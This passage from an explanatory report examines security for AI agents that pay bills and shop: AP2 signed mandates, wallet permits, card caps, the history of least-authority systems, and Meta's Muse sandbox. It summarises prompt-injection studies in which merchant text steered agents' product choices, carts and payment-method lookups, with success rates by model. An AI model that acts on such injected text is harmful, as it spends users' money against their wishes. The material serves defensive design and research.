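A third rule concerns handles, such as a shopping cart's identifier, which a server gives to an agent and the agent sends back with later calls. Servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and should tie each handle to the user it belongs to. Otherwise, a stranger who obtained the handle for Ana's cart could change its contents.

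These rules establish that Ana approved the agent's connection to a service. They leave open whether she approved a particular payment.

### What AP2 signs

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a user's approval in mandates, signed statements of what the agent is authorized to buy or pay. Version 0.1, from 2025, had three types of mandate. The April 2026 version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two. Each type has an open form that sets limits and a closed form that covers one finished transaction.

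| Version 0.1 | What it recorded | Closest equivalent in version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | What the user wanted to buy | Open Checkout and Payment Mandates |
| Cart mandate | The items and price the user approved | Closed Checkout Mandate |
| Payment mandate | Authority to pay for that cart | Closed Payment Mandate |

If Ana's electricity company accepted AP2, she could approve her bill like this:

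1. The agent finds the bill and asks the company for a checkout, a statement of what Ana is paying for and the total, $84.20. The company signs it.
2. The agent prepares a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Both contain the same hash, a short code computed from the signed checkout. Changing $84.20 to $8,420 would change the hash.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control, shows Ana the details. She approves, and her credential or that of a trusted agent provider signs both mandates.
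4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to Ana's wallet. The wallet checks it and returns a payment credential for this checkout.
5. The agent sends the Checkout Mandate and the credential to the electricity company, which compares the mandate with the checkout it signed. Its payment processor checks that the credential covers this checkout and takes the money.
6. The company and the payment processor return signed receipts.

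Each signature proves something fairly narrow.

| Signed record | What the signature proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The holder of this merchant key asked for $84.20 | Whether Ana owes it |
| Checkout Mandate | Ana's credential, or a provider the merchant trusts, approved this checkout | Whether the agent found the right bill |
| Payment Mandate | The same signer approved payment for this checkout | Whether Ana understood what she approved |
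| Receipts | The merchant and the payment processor accepted or rejected the mandates | Whether the company credited Ana's account |

A stranger registered as a merchant could send Ana a false bill and sign a valid checkout for it. The signatures would prevent anyone from altering the bill afterward, but wouldn't make it genuine.

Ana can also approve payments in advance. She might sign open mandates that let her agent pay the electricity company up to $120 before the 20th. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so someone who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key. When the bill arrives, the agent signs the closed mandates itself, and the wallet and the company check them against Ana's limits. Like the restrictions on a macaroon, these limits apply only if someone has written them into the open mandates.

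Under AP2, an agent should not present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. That rule is weak protection if it relies on the agent's good behavior, because AP2's security document treats every agent as a potential attacker. If the wallet and the company kept no record of earlier uses, an agent could spend Ana's $120 twice.

The same document calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible", so AP2 relies on limits to contain the damage.

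### Valid signatures on bad decisions

In 2026, three research teams tested how well this works. In January, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026) built a shopping agent on version 0.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When a merchant's product description contained hostile text, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials, compared with none of the 10 trials without the text. In six of the 10 attacks, the ranking clearly contradicted what the user wanted.

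In a second experiment, a dishonest user tried to get other customers' data from the agent and succeeded in 2 of 10 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 51 percent. Nothing checked whether the account belonged to the person in the session, though ordinary software could have done so. The ranking results are stronger, but they cover only a product's place in a list, and in this version the user still had to approve the cart before anything was bought.

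In August, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) looked at version 0.2 more broadly in *Beyond the Mandate*. They listed 48 threats, rated eight of them high-risk, and built five demonstrations covering all eight. In one, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50. The merchant's information leads the agent to request authority to spend up to $80, with no restriction on the payee. The user sees the higher limit, described as room for checkout costs, and approves it. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera.

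Every signature in this example is valid, but the merchant used the user's authority to set a spending limit, and nothing outside the model compared that limit with the $50 in the request. Aviv and colleagues recommend using a fixed rule to compare the two, and showing a screen that gives the exact maximum and says plainly when the agent may pay anyone.

The researchers had no complete public AP2 system to test, so they ran the demonstrations on their own system. Eight outside experts later rated a sample of the threats and agreed with the original severity level in 111 of 120 ratings. The severity ratings are therefore fairly reproducible, but they don't measure how often such attacks would succeed.

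In September, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) measured success rates on AP2's unmodified sample software. In the tests, an honest user gave the agent a request, and a dishonest merchant controlled only the text of its own listings.

| What the merchant's text changed | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Whose payment methods the agent looked up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 |
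| What went into the signed cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 |
| Which product the agent chose | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 |

The rates for payment methods and carts come from the last of three rounds, over which the researchers improved their wording. In the first round, the rates were 32 percent for payment methods and 14 percent for carts. A merchant who can keep revising a listing could improve its wording in the same way, so the later rates are a reasonable estimate of what a persistent attacker would achieve but overstate what a casual one would.

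Attacks on the choice of product are the hardest to stop because the merchant's text makes a false factual claim and gives no instruction, so training a model to ignore strangers' instructions doesn't apply. These attacks succeeded against all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3 to 73.3 percent, and 41.1 percent of the time against GPT-5.5. They succeeded only 1.2 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5, which often resisted by treating the claim as something to check with the merchant. Models can evidently learn to do this, but the designers of a payment protocol can't choose which model its users run.

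Louck and colleagues also designed a defense that treats the user's signed request as a grant of limited authority. The software takes the account from the signed-in session, so the agent can no longer choose which account's payment methods to request. Other checks compare the cart with the products and prices the merchant displayed. These measures stopped the attacks on payment methods and carts without blocking legitimate purchases.

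They rejected none of the 68 carts in which the merchant had only influenced the choice, since each contained a real product at its displayed price. To catch these, the defense asks the user to confirm whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that fits the request. This flagged all 68 carts, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product that stated no budget. It interrupted none of the 8 that stated one. Stating a budget therefore reduces unnecessary confirmations, but a generous budget would also make it easier for a dishonest merchant to steer the agent to a more expensive product.

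All three studies found that a valid signature doesn't show that the decision behind it was sound. The same is true of a signature on a paper check, and AP2 doesn't guarantee sound decisions. Its signatures do prevent a merchant from raising a price after approval and make it harder to reuse an approval for another purchase. But a person who relies on an agent to compare products sees only the agent's choice on the approval screen, without the alternatives, and may have no reason to object.

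Paying Ana's bill is easier to protect than shopping for her, because her platform can check the company's account against her saved payees, and the company knows what she owes. There is no similar record of which basketball shoes she should buy.

### When the wallet signs more than Ana approved

A payment can also go wrong after a sound decision. AP2's mandates describe a purchase by its merchants, prices and dates. If the agent pays with a stablecoin, a digital currency meant to keep a fixed value, the wallet must sign a separate object that a program on a blockchain will carry out. That program enforces only the terms in the object, not those in the mandate.

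You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized*, studied this gap in November. Write Auth(s) for every sequence of transfers that someone holding the signed object s could cause, and M for every sequence that the mandate allows. The object stays within the mandate if:

Auth(s) ⊆ M

This tests authority in Miller's sense, because it includes what anyone could do with the object later. For the 13 kinds of wallet object they studied, You and colleagues proved that an object granting power to move money can pass the test only if it fixes who can receive the money, limits the total, keeps every transfer within the permitted time, and specifies the right currency and blockchain.

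A permit, a common way to authorize a payment, does not guarantee that the payment follows the mandate, even when all the permit's visible details are right. It names a "spender" who may withdraw a certain sum, but the spender chooses where the money goes. Its deadline limits when someone can register the permit, not when the spender can use it. In one test, a permit named the correct merchant as spender, for exactly the 285.09 USDC the mandate allowed (USDC is a stablecoin worth about a dollar). The mandate expired after 46.4 hours. An attacker registered the permit before its deadline, waited, and moved the full amount to another address 30 days after the mandate expired.

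Suppose Ana's mandate allows her to pay the electricity company $84.20 by midnight.

| What the wallet signs | Who could receive money | Most that could leave | Last possible transfer | Within the mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single-use transfer to the company, valid until midnight | The company | $84.20 | Midnight | Yes |
| A permit with the company as spender | Anyone the spender chooses | $84.20 | No limit | No |
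| Two single-use transfers, because the agent retried after an error | The company | $168.40 | Midnight | No |

The permit is a risk even if the electricity company is honest, because a thief who steals the company's key next month could use the permit. In the retry, each transfer is correct by itself, so checking one signature at a time will miss the problem.

You et al. generated 2,130 wallet objects and ran nearly 63,000 programs to see what an attacker could do with them. The programs broke the mandate with 1,680 objects. Of these, 265 had passed both a check of the visible fields and expiry date and a check against a list of approved addresses. Simulating the intended payment before signing, a common safety measure, accepted 840 because it tests only one way to use the object.

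The researchers' checker, Closure, calculates the possible recipients, total and times from the rules of the program that will carry out the payment. It rejected all 1,680 bad objects and accepted the other 450. The researchers wrote both the checker and most of the attacks, so they also ran a tool that generates its own sequences of actions. That tool found no violation by any object Closure had accepted. The 265 objects don't provide a failure rate for real wallets, because the researchers chose the mix to cover many kinds of mistake.

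*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of real payments, suggests that the gap is often narrower in practice. It sampled 26,653 USDC payments on the Base blockchain and found that, for 98.7 percent of them, anyone holding the signature could have submitted the payment. But signatures of this kind fix the recipient and the amount, so whoever submits one can only pay the intended recipient. They usually don't specify which order the payment is for, however, so if two orders cost the same, a dishonest intermediary could present a payment for one as payment for the other.

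### Cards, caps and lists

With card payments, unlike blockchain payments, the issuing bank can enforce limits on how a credential is used. It can check the merchant, amount and expiry date before any money moves. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, gives agents a limited-use card credential of this kind.

People can get much the same protection without a new protocol by using a virtual card, an extra card number that draws on an existing account. Some issuers let the customer restrict the number to a single merchant and set a spending limit. If Ana gave her agent a virtual card that worked once, only at the electricity company, for up to $84.20, it would work much like `payBill`. Even if the agent revealed the card number to a stranger, the stranger couldn't use it elsewhere.

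Payee allowlists and spending caps are simpler still. Louck and colleagues tested both on carts that a merchant had successfully manipulated. A list of approved payees stopped all 634 attempts to redirect a payment. A cap set at the price the user had asked for stopped all 534 inflated prices and all 567 switches to a more expensive product. The cap stopped none of the 597 carts with an unrequested extra, because the total hadn't changed.

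| Limit | Payment to a stranger | Price above the cap | Wrong item within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee allowlist | Stops it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Spending cap | Allows it up to the cap | Stops it | Allows it |
| Single-merchant card with a cap | Stops it | Stops it | Allows it |

For a regular bill, the card with a cap is probably enough. The bank's software enforces the cap, so it works whichever model the agent uses and however often injected text misleads it. The cap has to apply outside the model because toolkits such as Stripe's leave it to the developer to check each payment.

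The effect of a merchant restriction depends on which business the transaction names as the merchant. Aviv and colleagues point out that a marketplace can appear in an AP2 transaction as one merchant while a seller behind it sets the terms and supplies the goods. A card restricted to that marketplace would let the agent buy from any seller on it. The same would happen on an all-in-one platform that collected payments for its mini-programs under its own name.

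Mandates are more useful when Ana can't name the merchant in advance, or when several companies need proof of what she approved. She could use both a capped card to limit her loss and a mandate to record what the payment was for.

### Who pays for the mistake

If a thief steals Ana's card number, she can tell her bank that she didn't authorize the payment. Her position is weaker if her own agent used the card as she had allowed but bought the wrong thing.

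In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. But if a customer gives someone else the means to use the account, that person's transfers generally count as authorized until the customer tells the bank to stop them. This rule suits a card lent to a relative, but it is much less clear how it applies to software acting on a stranger's text, since Ana gave the agent access without ever agreeing to the payment.

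Banks, platforms and consumer advocates already have a similar dispute over scams that trick people into sending money themselves. American banking groups have opposed a general duty to refund these payments. They argue that the customer authorized them, that guaranteed refunds would attract more fraud, and that the social media and phone companies that carry the scams should share the cost. Online platforms have generally resisted paying for losses from scams that begin on their services. Consumer advocates, including the National Consumer Law Center, want the law to protect people who were deceived into paying, with the sender's and recipient's banks sharing the loss.

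Britain has moved toward the advocates' position. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of such scams up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The scheme covers bank transfers and excludes ordinary disputes with merchants over goods. It was also designed for cases in which someone deceived the customer. If a false bill deceives only Ana's agent, and the agent pays it while she is asleep, it is debatable whether she qualifies for a refund.

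AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute over who should pay, but AP2 leaves the process for resolving disputes to others. The evidence may favor the merchant. In the camera example, the signed record would show that the user approved a limit of $80, while the original request for a camera under $50 might exist only in the user's conversation with the agent. When the user approves a finished cart, version 0.2 doesn't require a signed record of what they first asked for. If Ana's platform kept her own words with the mandate, she would have a much better chance of proving that the agent bought the wrong thing.

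A sensible rule would place the loss on whoever could have made the check that was missed. If a wallet pays more than the mandate allows, its provider should cover the excess, and a merchant that lies about its products should refund the buyer. If the approval screen hid the real limit, the company that runs it should pay. This rule is harder to apply on an all-in-one platform, because AP2 lets one company perform every role in a transaction. Ana's platform could run the agent, the approval screen, the wallet and the shop, and would then hold most of the evidence in any dispute about its own mistake.

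## Why have earlier least-authority systems failed in practice?

Mandates, tool-call policies and provenance labels are too new for anyone to know how well they will work for millions of users. Older systems designed to give programs only the authority they needed have a longer record, and much of it is discouraging. The closest precedent comes from the all-in-one platforms themselves. WeChat has had to confine other companies' code since it introduced mini-programs in 2017.

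### Three identities for one mini-program

Before a super-app lets a mini-program use a sensitive function, such as one that returns the user's phone number, it has to establish who is asking. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Identity Confusion in WebView-based Mobile App-in-app Ecosystems*, found that platforms relied on three kinds of identity:

- An app ID identifies the mini-program.
- A web domain identifies the site that supplied the page on the screen, since mini-programs often load pages from the web.
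- A capability, in these super-apps, is a secret string that the platform checks for a match. Any code that gets a copy can use it, so it is closer to a password than to Hardy's unforgeable reference.

These identities can belong to different parties. A trusted mini-program may display a page from an untrusted site, an untrusted mini-program may display a page from a trusted site, and either may obtain a capability meant for someone else. The researchers use the term identity confusion for cases where the platform grants a right to one identity and an unintended party uses it. Suppose Ana's electricity company has a mini-program that is allowed to read her phone number and that shows another company's advertisement. If the platform checks only the app ID, the advertisement can read her number too.

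The researchers examined 47 popular super-apps, some of which checked more than one identity.

| Identity checked | Super-apps that checked it | Super-apps where the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| App ID | 38 | 38 |
| Web domain | 15 | 15 |
| Capability | 2 | 2 |
| None | 9 | No check to defeat |

An outsider could use functions reserved for others in 38 of the apps and obtain private data in 35. The flaw did little harm in a few apps, such as the music service Kugou, because they offered nothing sensitive to mini-programs.

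WeChat checked the identities of the page, the mini-program and the capability holder separately, but not whether they belonged together, so an outsider could still get through. In the researchers' main example, WeChat misjudged which site a page came from and let it load inside the mini-program of the shopping company Pinduoduo. Pinduoduo's server then issued a capability to the page without checking who had asked for it. The page could then use Pinduoduo's authority to install software on an Android phone. The researchers recommend that platforms require all three identities to match before allowing a sensitive call.

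Platforms also had more functions to protect than they documented. About half of the functions in the 15 most popular super-apps were undocumented, and at least 160 of the 200 that the researchers sampled were privileged. One of these functions, which Alipay had intended for its own use, could reach the servers that manage users' financial accounts, but any mini-program could call it.

Toutiao, a news app, had the same flaw in its app ID check, but the consequences were much less serious. Toutiao handled calls to its undocumented functions in a second sandbox that restricted what they could do, and the researchers could not use the flaw to gain real access.

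Even when a platform identifies a mini-program correctly, it may grant permissions too broadly. In 21 of the super-apps, when a user approved one site's permission request, the platform gave the permission to the whole mini-program, including any other site it displayed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Demystifying Cookie Sharing Risks in WebView-based Mobile App-in-app Ecosystems* that separate mini-programs could also exchange data without authorization because they shared one browser component and its cookies.

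### Keys that developers gave away

Identity confusion is mostly the platforms' fault, but platforms also rely on millions of developers to do part of the security work. WeChat gives each mini-program an app secret, a key that the developer's server uses to prove to WeChat that it acts for the mini-program. The secret should stay on that server, because the mini-program's code runs on users' phones, where anyone with the right tools can read it.

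In *Don't Leak Your Keys*, Zhang, Yang and Lin (2023) scanned 3,450,586 WeChat mini-programs and found the app secret in the code of 40,880, or about 1.2 percent. The developers who had exposed it included Nestlé, HP and Tencent itself. An outsider with the secret could use services the developer had paid for. If the mini-program identified customers by phone number, the outsider could also get into other people's accounts by using the secret to pass off a false number as one supplied by WeChat. WeChat's encryption worked as intended, but it depended on every developer keeping this key out of the mini-program's code.

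*Measuring the Leakage and Exploitability of Authentication Secrets in Super-apps* (Baskaran, Mannan and colleagues, 2023) found a much higher rate, with valid secrets in 36,425 of 110,993 WeChat mini-programs, or 32.8 percent. The samples evidently differ, so neither rate is a safe estimate for WeChat as a whole. WeChat already offered a good defense, a list of the server addresses allowed to use the secret, but it was off by default, and 33 of the 110,993 mini-programs had turned it on.

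Developers make similar mistakes with sign-in. WeChat's login gives the developer's server Ana's identifier and a temporary session key that protects data such as her phone number. The key should stay on the server, which should accept an identity only from a fresh exchange with WeChat. *Mini-Programs, Mega-Problems* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, July 2026) reports 1,834 cases of misuse in 1,688 of the 10,800 WeChat and Baidu mini-programs studied, all of which used the platforms' sign-in. The misuse rate was 13.8 percent on WeChat and 45.4 percent on Baidu.

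| What the developer's server did | Cases | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the session key to the phone before sign-in was complete | 484 | Sign in as someone else |
| Sent the session key to the phone afterward | 768 | Falsify later data that the platform had protected |
| Accepted a permanent identifier as proof of identity | 259 | Sign in as anyone whose identifier they had |
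| Accepted an unprotected phone number as proof of identity | 323 | Sign in as anyone whose number they knew |

In the last two cases, the server required something that identifies Ana but no proof that she was the one presenting it. Meta's support assistant had much the same flaw with email addresses.

When the researchers checked 150 mini-programs that the tool had flagged, they found only three false alarms. They also found developers who had renamed fields to get past WeChat's checks. One named the key `session_key` on Baidu but `sk` on WeChat, which evaded an automated scan for the longer name but did not protect users.

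### What the platforms repaired

The platforms responded to all of these findings, with mixed results.

| Problem | Repair | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Identity confusion | By publication, 29 of the 47 super-apps had confirmed the flaws and 19 had fixed them | One of TikTok's patches could still be bypassed |
| Leaked app secrets | WeChat began rejecting new mini-programs that contained their secret, and added a way for developers to verify data | 99.6 percent of the secrets from the 2021 sample still worked in 2023 |
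| Sign-in misuse | Tencent fixed a flaw in its own design that exposed part of each session key | Baidu was still fixing a worse version, and other mistakes were on developers' servers |

WeChat's new rule for app secrets prevented further leaks but did not cancel the secrets already exposed. Canceling them would have required WeChat to issue new ones, which would have interrupted any mini-program whose developer did not install its new secret promptly. When Zhang and colleagues checked the repairs, they found that some developers had replaced their secrets after a warning but put the new ones in the same exposed place.

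According to Baskaran and colleagues, Alipay avoids this problem because its mini-programs obtain access through a temporary authorization, so developers never receive a permanent secret that they could leak.

### Android apps that lent out their permissions

Android started with a stricter model than desktop computers. Each app ran separately, with only the permissions that the user had approved. But apps could send each other requests, and an app with a permission might use it on behalf of an app that lacked it. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) described this as a special case of Hardy's confused deputy.

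Researchers surveyed 872 apps and found that 320 (37 percent) had both sensitive permissions and an interface that other apps could call. These apps were at risk but not necessarily vulnerable, so the researchers looked more closely at the 16 system apps that came with every phone and found 15 working attacks on 5 of them. For example, the Settings app would turn location tracking on or off for any app that sent it a request, because it didn't check that the request came from its own buttons.

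Their remedy was to reduce an app's permissions whenever it received a request from an app with fewer. If a game with no permissions asked the Settings app to turn on location tracking, Settings would lose its permission to do so while handling the request. This stopped all the attacks they had found. It also did not depend on developers, who had little reason to help because the attacks harmed users and not the developers' own apps.

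The new rule would have caused problems for apps that cooperated legitimately. Beer Cloud, an app for finding bars that serve a particular beer, used a separate barcode scanner to read the label. Under the rule, the scanner would have lost camera access when Beer Cloud called it, unless Beer Cloud also had camera permission. Beer Cloud would therefore have had to request a permission it never used itself. Another app would have needed four extra permissions to identify a song that was playing.

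This problem is inherent in deputies, which are useful because they have authority that their callers lack. Hardy's compiler could not have recorded its statistics if it had been limited to each customer's rights. Similarly, a platform that reduced Ana's agent to a stranger's permissions whenever it read a stranger's message would also stop it from paying her electricity bill.

Android still had confused deputies years later. *FReD*, a study of how Android's system services handle files, found 12 confused deputies that other apps could reach on three devices running Android 10. Five were given official vulnerability numbers, and all five were rated moderate in severity.

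### The permissions nobody read

Android also relied on users to refuse excessive permissions. In 2012, it showed them a list of permissions when they installed an app, and they could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues tested this that year in *Android Permissions*, with an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25.

In both the survey and laboratory groups, 17 percent paid attention to permissions during an installation, and 42 percent of the laboratory group did not know that permissions existed. Attention alone would not have been enough, because only 3 percent of the survey group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

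Still, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe in detail a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. The researchers thought this minority could protect others by writing reviews. That is plausible for an app with thousands of users who all see the same list of permissions. Reviews would help much less with an agent's request to pay a particular bill, because only Ana will see that request.

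### Java's unwritten policies

Java's Security Manager required more work from developers than from users. It was part of the first version of Java in the 1990s, when web pages often ran small Java programs that the user had no reason to trust. A policy listed what each piece of code could do, and the Security Manager checked that policy before sensitive operations such as opening a file. *JEP 411* (2021), a formal proposal from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, marked the Security Manager for removal.

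Java's Security Manager failed partly because writing a policy took so much work. A developer who only wanted to keep a program out of certain folders could not write just that rule. Once turned on, the Security Manager blocked every sensitive operation the policy did not allow, so the developer also had to list all the other sensitive operations that the program and its libraries might perform, and few developers knew what those were.

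The other main difficulty resembles Beer Cloud's. The Security Manager checked the permissions of all the code that led to an operation. If an application called a library that wrote to a log file, both needed permission to write the file, even though the application never touched it. A library could avoid this by declaring that it was acting on its own authority, but its developers then had to prevent callers from misusing that authority. Felt and colleagues had noted that their Android defense used the same logic as this kind of check.

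Java's Security Manager created a lot of work for the programmers who maintained Java's own libraries. More than 1,000 methods had to check permissions, and 1,200 had to raise their own privileges, according to Inside Java (2024), a site run by Oracle's Java team. Programmers had to keep both sets correct whenever they changed the libraries. Yet few applications turned the Security Manager on, and most of those granted all permissions anyway, according to Mullan and Buckley in *JEP 486*, the proposal to disable it permanently. Java 24, released in 2025, did so, and Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* says that a future version will remove what is left of it.

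Some Java developers objected to the Security Manager's removal. Foojay's *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security* argues that library code now runs with all the permissions of its process, so an attacker who gets into the process can do whatever the process can. This is correct, and the few developers who had written careful policies lost protection. Nothing changed for most applications, because their libraries had always run that way. The Java team cited low use, but also thought the Security Manager did little against modern attacks that work through malicious data. Designers of agent platforms should take that reason seriously, since prompt injection is an attack of this kind.

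### Capability desktops and web sandboxes

Capability-based systems avoided some of these problems. Polaris, from Hewlett-Packard, needed no changes to Windows programs and asked users no extra questions. It gave a program access to a file when the user opened that file, which suits programs that work on one file at a time. But a spreadsheet that takes figures from a second file needs access to that file too, and opening the first does not grant it. Windows never adopted Polaris, so people had to install it separately.

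The DarpaBrowser, which Combex built for the US defense research agency DARPA, was a harder test. Its designers assumed that the part of the browser that draws web pages was malicious, and used capabilities to confine it. David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed the browser in *A Security Analysis of the Combex DarpaBrowser Architecture* (2002). They considered the task at or beyond the limits of existing security technology. They found the architecture promising but were not ready to endorse the system for high-risk use.

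One concern was the layer between the capability system and Java's ordinary libraries. Those libraries had not been designed for capabilities, so Combex's programmers had to decide which functions were safe to expose, a process they called "taming". A single wrong decision could let a malicious component escape its restrictions, even if the rest of the design was sound.

Google's Caja had the same task on a larger scale. It let a website include JavaScript from other companies without giving that code access to the whole page, and both Google and Yahoo used it. Caja had to provide safe versions of the features browsers offer to JavaScript, and browsers kept adding more. Google archived the project in January 2021, saying it had not kept up with research on web security and had several reported vulnerabilities. Google advised users to move to other tools.

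Caja's main problem was therefore maintenance, as it was for the Security Manager. Both had to control access to a large, growing library that other people had written assuming code could use all of it. WeChat's agent platform has a similar problem, because somebody has to review the functions of millions of mini-programs.

### Approval fatigue with agents

Agents ask for permission far more often than apps did at installation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks before it runs many commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests.

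The 93 percent approval rate does not prove that users were careless. If 93 percent of the requests were reasonable, a user who read every request could have the same approval rate as one who read none. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how many harmful requests users refuse, which the approval rate does not measure.

Stronger evidence is that experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without asking them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Many had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

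This is a sensible way to supervise a programmer's agent, because the user can usually undo a bad change to a file. It would not work for Ana's payments, because interrupting the agent a minute after it sends money to a stranger will not bring the money back. Her platform also can't assume she would watch as closely as a programmer who has chosen to work with an agent all day.

Platforms can ask for permission less often by making more actions safe to run without it. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that a sandbox limiting which files and network addresses Claude Code could reach had cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. Each prompt has a better chance of being read when there are fewer of them, although Anthropic's figure does not show that people read the remaining ones more carefully.

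### Separating the causes

Coarse permissions made several of these failures worse, most clearly in mini-programs. *A Small Leak Will Sink Many Ships* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 2,580 functions on nine platforms. The platforms group sensitive functions into scopes. Once the user approves a scope, the mini-program can use every function in it, so the user can't allow one function without allowing the others.

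The same study contains some evidence of a commercial cause. Host apps let certain partner companies' mini-programs access sensitive data, such as the user's location, without a permission request. Platforms have a clear motive to make access easy. Yang and colleagues report that more than 20 large mobile platforms have adopted mini-programs to gain loyal users and profit, and that WeChat's mini-programs had handled over 2.7 trillion yuan in transactions.

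Platforms' financial motive for weak rules is the least well-documented of these causes. Some platforms waived their own rules for partners, but the record doesn't show how often money was the reason for a weak rule elsewhere. Platforms also have a financial reason to keep rules strict, because they lose money and trust when fraud spreads. That may be why WeChat withdrew payment calls from its agent functions in July 2026.

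| Cause | Clearest case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse permissions | Mini-program scopes | One approval opened every function in the group |
| The cost of writing policy | Java's Security Manager | Few applications used it, and most of those allowed everything |
| Broken compatibility | The 2011 defense for Android | Apps would have needed permissions they had no use for |
| Prompts approved by habit | Android's installation screen | 17 percent of users paid attention |
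| Flaws in the enforcing host | Identity confusion | None of the 47 super-apps reliably established who was calling |
| Gains from broad access | Partners' mini-programs | Some platforms did not ask the user at all |

The app secrets leaked mostly because setting policy takes work. Each developer had a small amount of security work to do and little to gain from it, so a protection that was off by default stayed off almost everywhere.

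Fixing some of these causes makes others worse. If a platform replaces one coarse permission with ten precise ones, somebody has to make ten decisions. Users who have to make them see more prompts and read fewer. If the decisions go to developers instead, they have more policy to write, and many will allow everything, as most of the Security Manager's users did. MiniScope accepts broad OAuth scopes for this reason.

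Flaws in the host are different because users and developers can't compensate for them. Even if Ana read every prompt and approved only what she needed, identity confusion would still let the wrong page use a permission she had granted to another. An agent adds another identity to track, since the platform now has to know which mini-program is calling, for which user, and on whose instruction.

### What the successes had in common

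Some least-authority designs have worked so well that people seldom notice them. The most familiar are file pickers, which work like the powerbox for Ana's bills. When a mini-program needs a photo, WeChat opens a chooser and gives it only the pictures the user selects, with no separate permission request.

A picker is safe only if it hands over exactly what the user picked. Zhang and colleagues found a city chooser on Alipay that could also detect the user's location. Users who selected the detected city unknowingly gave the mini-program their coordinates, even when they had turned off its location permission.

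Browser sandboxes confine code without security prompts. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (2008), by Adam Barth, Collin Jackson and Charles Reis, describes how Google's browser puts the complicated code that interprets web pages in a separate process with no direct access to the user's files. An attacker who takes over that process needs a second flaw to get out of it. Attackers have found such flaws, but the sandbox still makes a successful attack considerably harder. It also had to work with existing websites, so developers did not need to change them. For uploads, the trusted part of the browser shows a file picker and lets the confined process read only the chosen file.

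Hardened JavaScript, which grew partly out of the work on Caja, locks the language's built-in objects so that one piece of code can't tamper with what another relies on. Code then receives only the objects that someone passes to it. The cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask uses Hardened JavaScript to run extensions written by other developers. Hardened JavaScript succeeded where Caja struggled partly because it attempts less. Caja tried to make most of a web page safe, while Hardened JavaScript secures the language, which changes slowly, and leaves each product to decide which few outside functions to pass in.

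All three successes have a narrow boundary that a small group of specialists can maintain. Users do not have to answer security questions, and most developers can ignore the mechanism or make modest changes. These features aren't sufficient, since Polaris also required little of users and developers and still disappeared. The difference may be that browser sandboxes and file pickers came with products people already used, while Polaris had to be installed separately. Three successes chosen in hindsight are weak evidence for a general rule, but people already use all-in-one platforms, so a platform can turn on a protection for everyone, as WeChat could have done with its list of server addresses.

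Agents fit this pattern only in part. A file picker adds no work because people who want to send a photo have to choose one anyway, but people use an agent largely to avoid such choices. Ana might happily pick her electricity bill from a list, since she would want to see the amount before paying. But if she asks the agent to plan a week of meals and order the ingredients, the order may include forty items from three shops, and if she had to use a picker for each, she would be doing the shopping herself.

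## What limits do current platforms put on their agents, and what would those limits stop?

Ana won't approve forty grocery items one at a time, so her platform has to decide which actions the agent may take without asking, and enforce that decision outside the model's control. Meta has described in some detail how it does this in Muse, the personal agent it launched in the United States on 8 September 2026.

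People talk to Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp. It can read and send email, fill in forms, book travel and buy things, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Meta vice president Sheasha (2026) accepts that any such agent will make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. Meta's engineers therefore assumed that the agent might be under attack and tried to limit what it could do during one. They had good reason to, since Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* states that the model behind Muse is susceptible to prompt injection when it works as an agent.

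### Two compartments and a gate

Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud. The machine has two compartments. The runtime cell holds the agent's software, the user's working files and any tools the agent runs. The other compartment holds the user's credentials and the programs that enforce security. An attacker who gained full administrator rights inside the cell would have no special rights outside it, because the rest of the machine treats the cell's administrator as an ordinary user.

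Some of the programs outside the cell screen the model's inputs and outputs, partly to detect prompt injections. These detectors have the same weaknesses that adaptive attackers have exposed in others. Muse relies more on a separate program called Sentinel. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Sentinel must approve anything the agent does before it reaches the internet.

Suppose Ana connects her email and asks Muse to tell the electricity company that her bill looks wrong. Published descriptions of the design imply roughly this sequence:

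1. The model proposes an email, and the software in the cell prepares a request to the mail service. Where Ana's access token should go, the request has only a stand-in.
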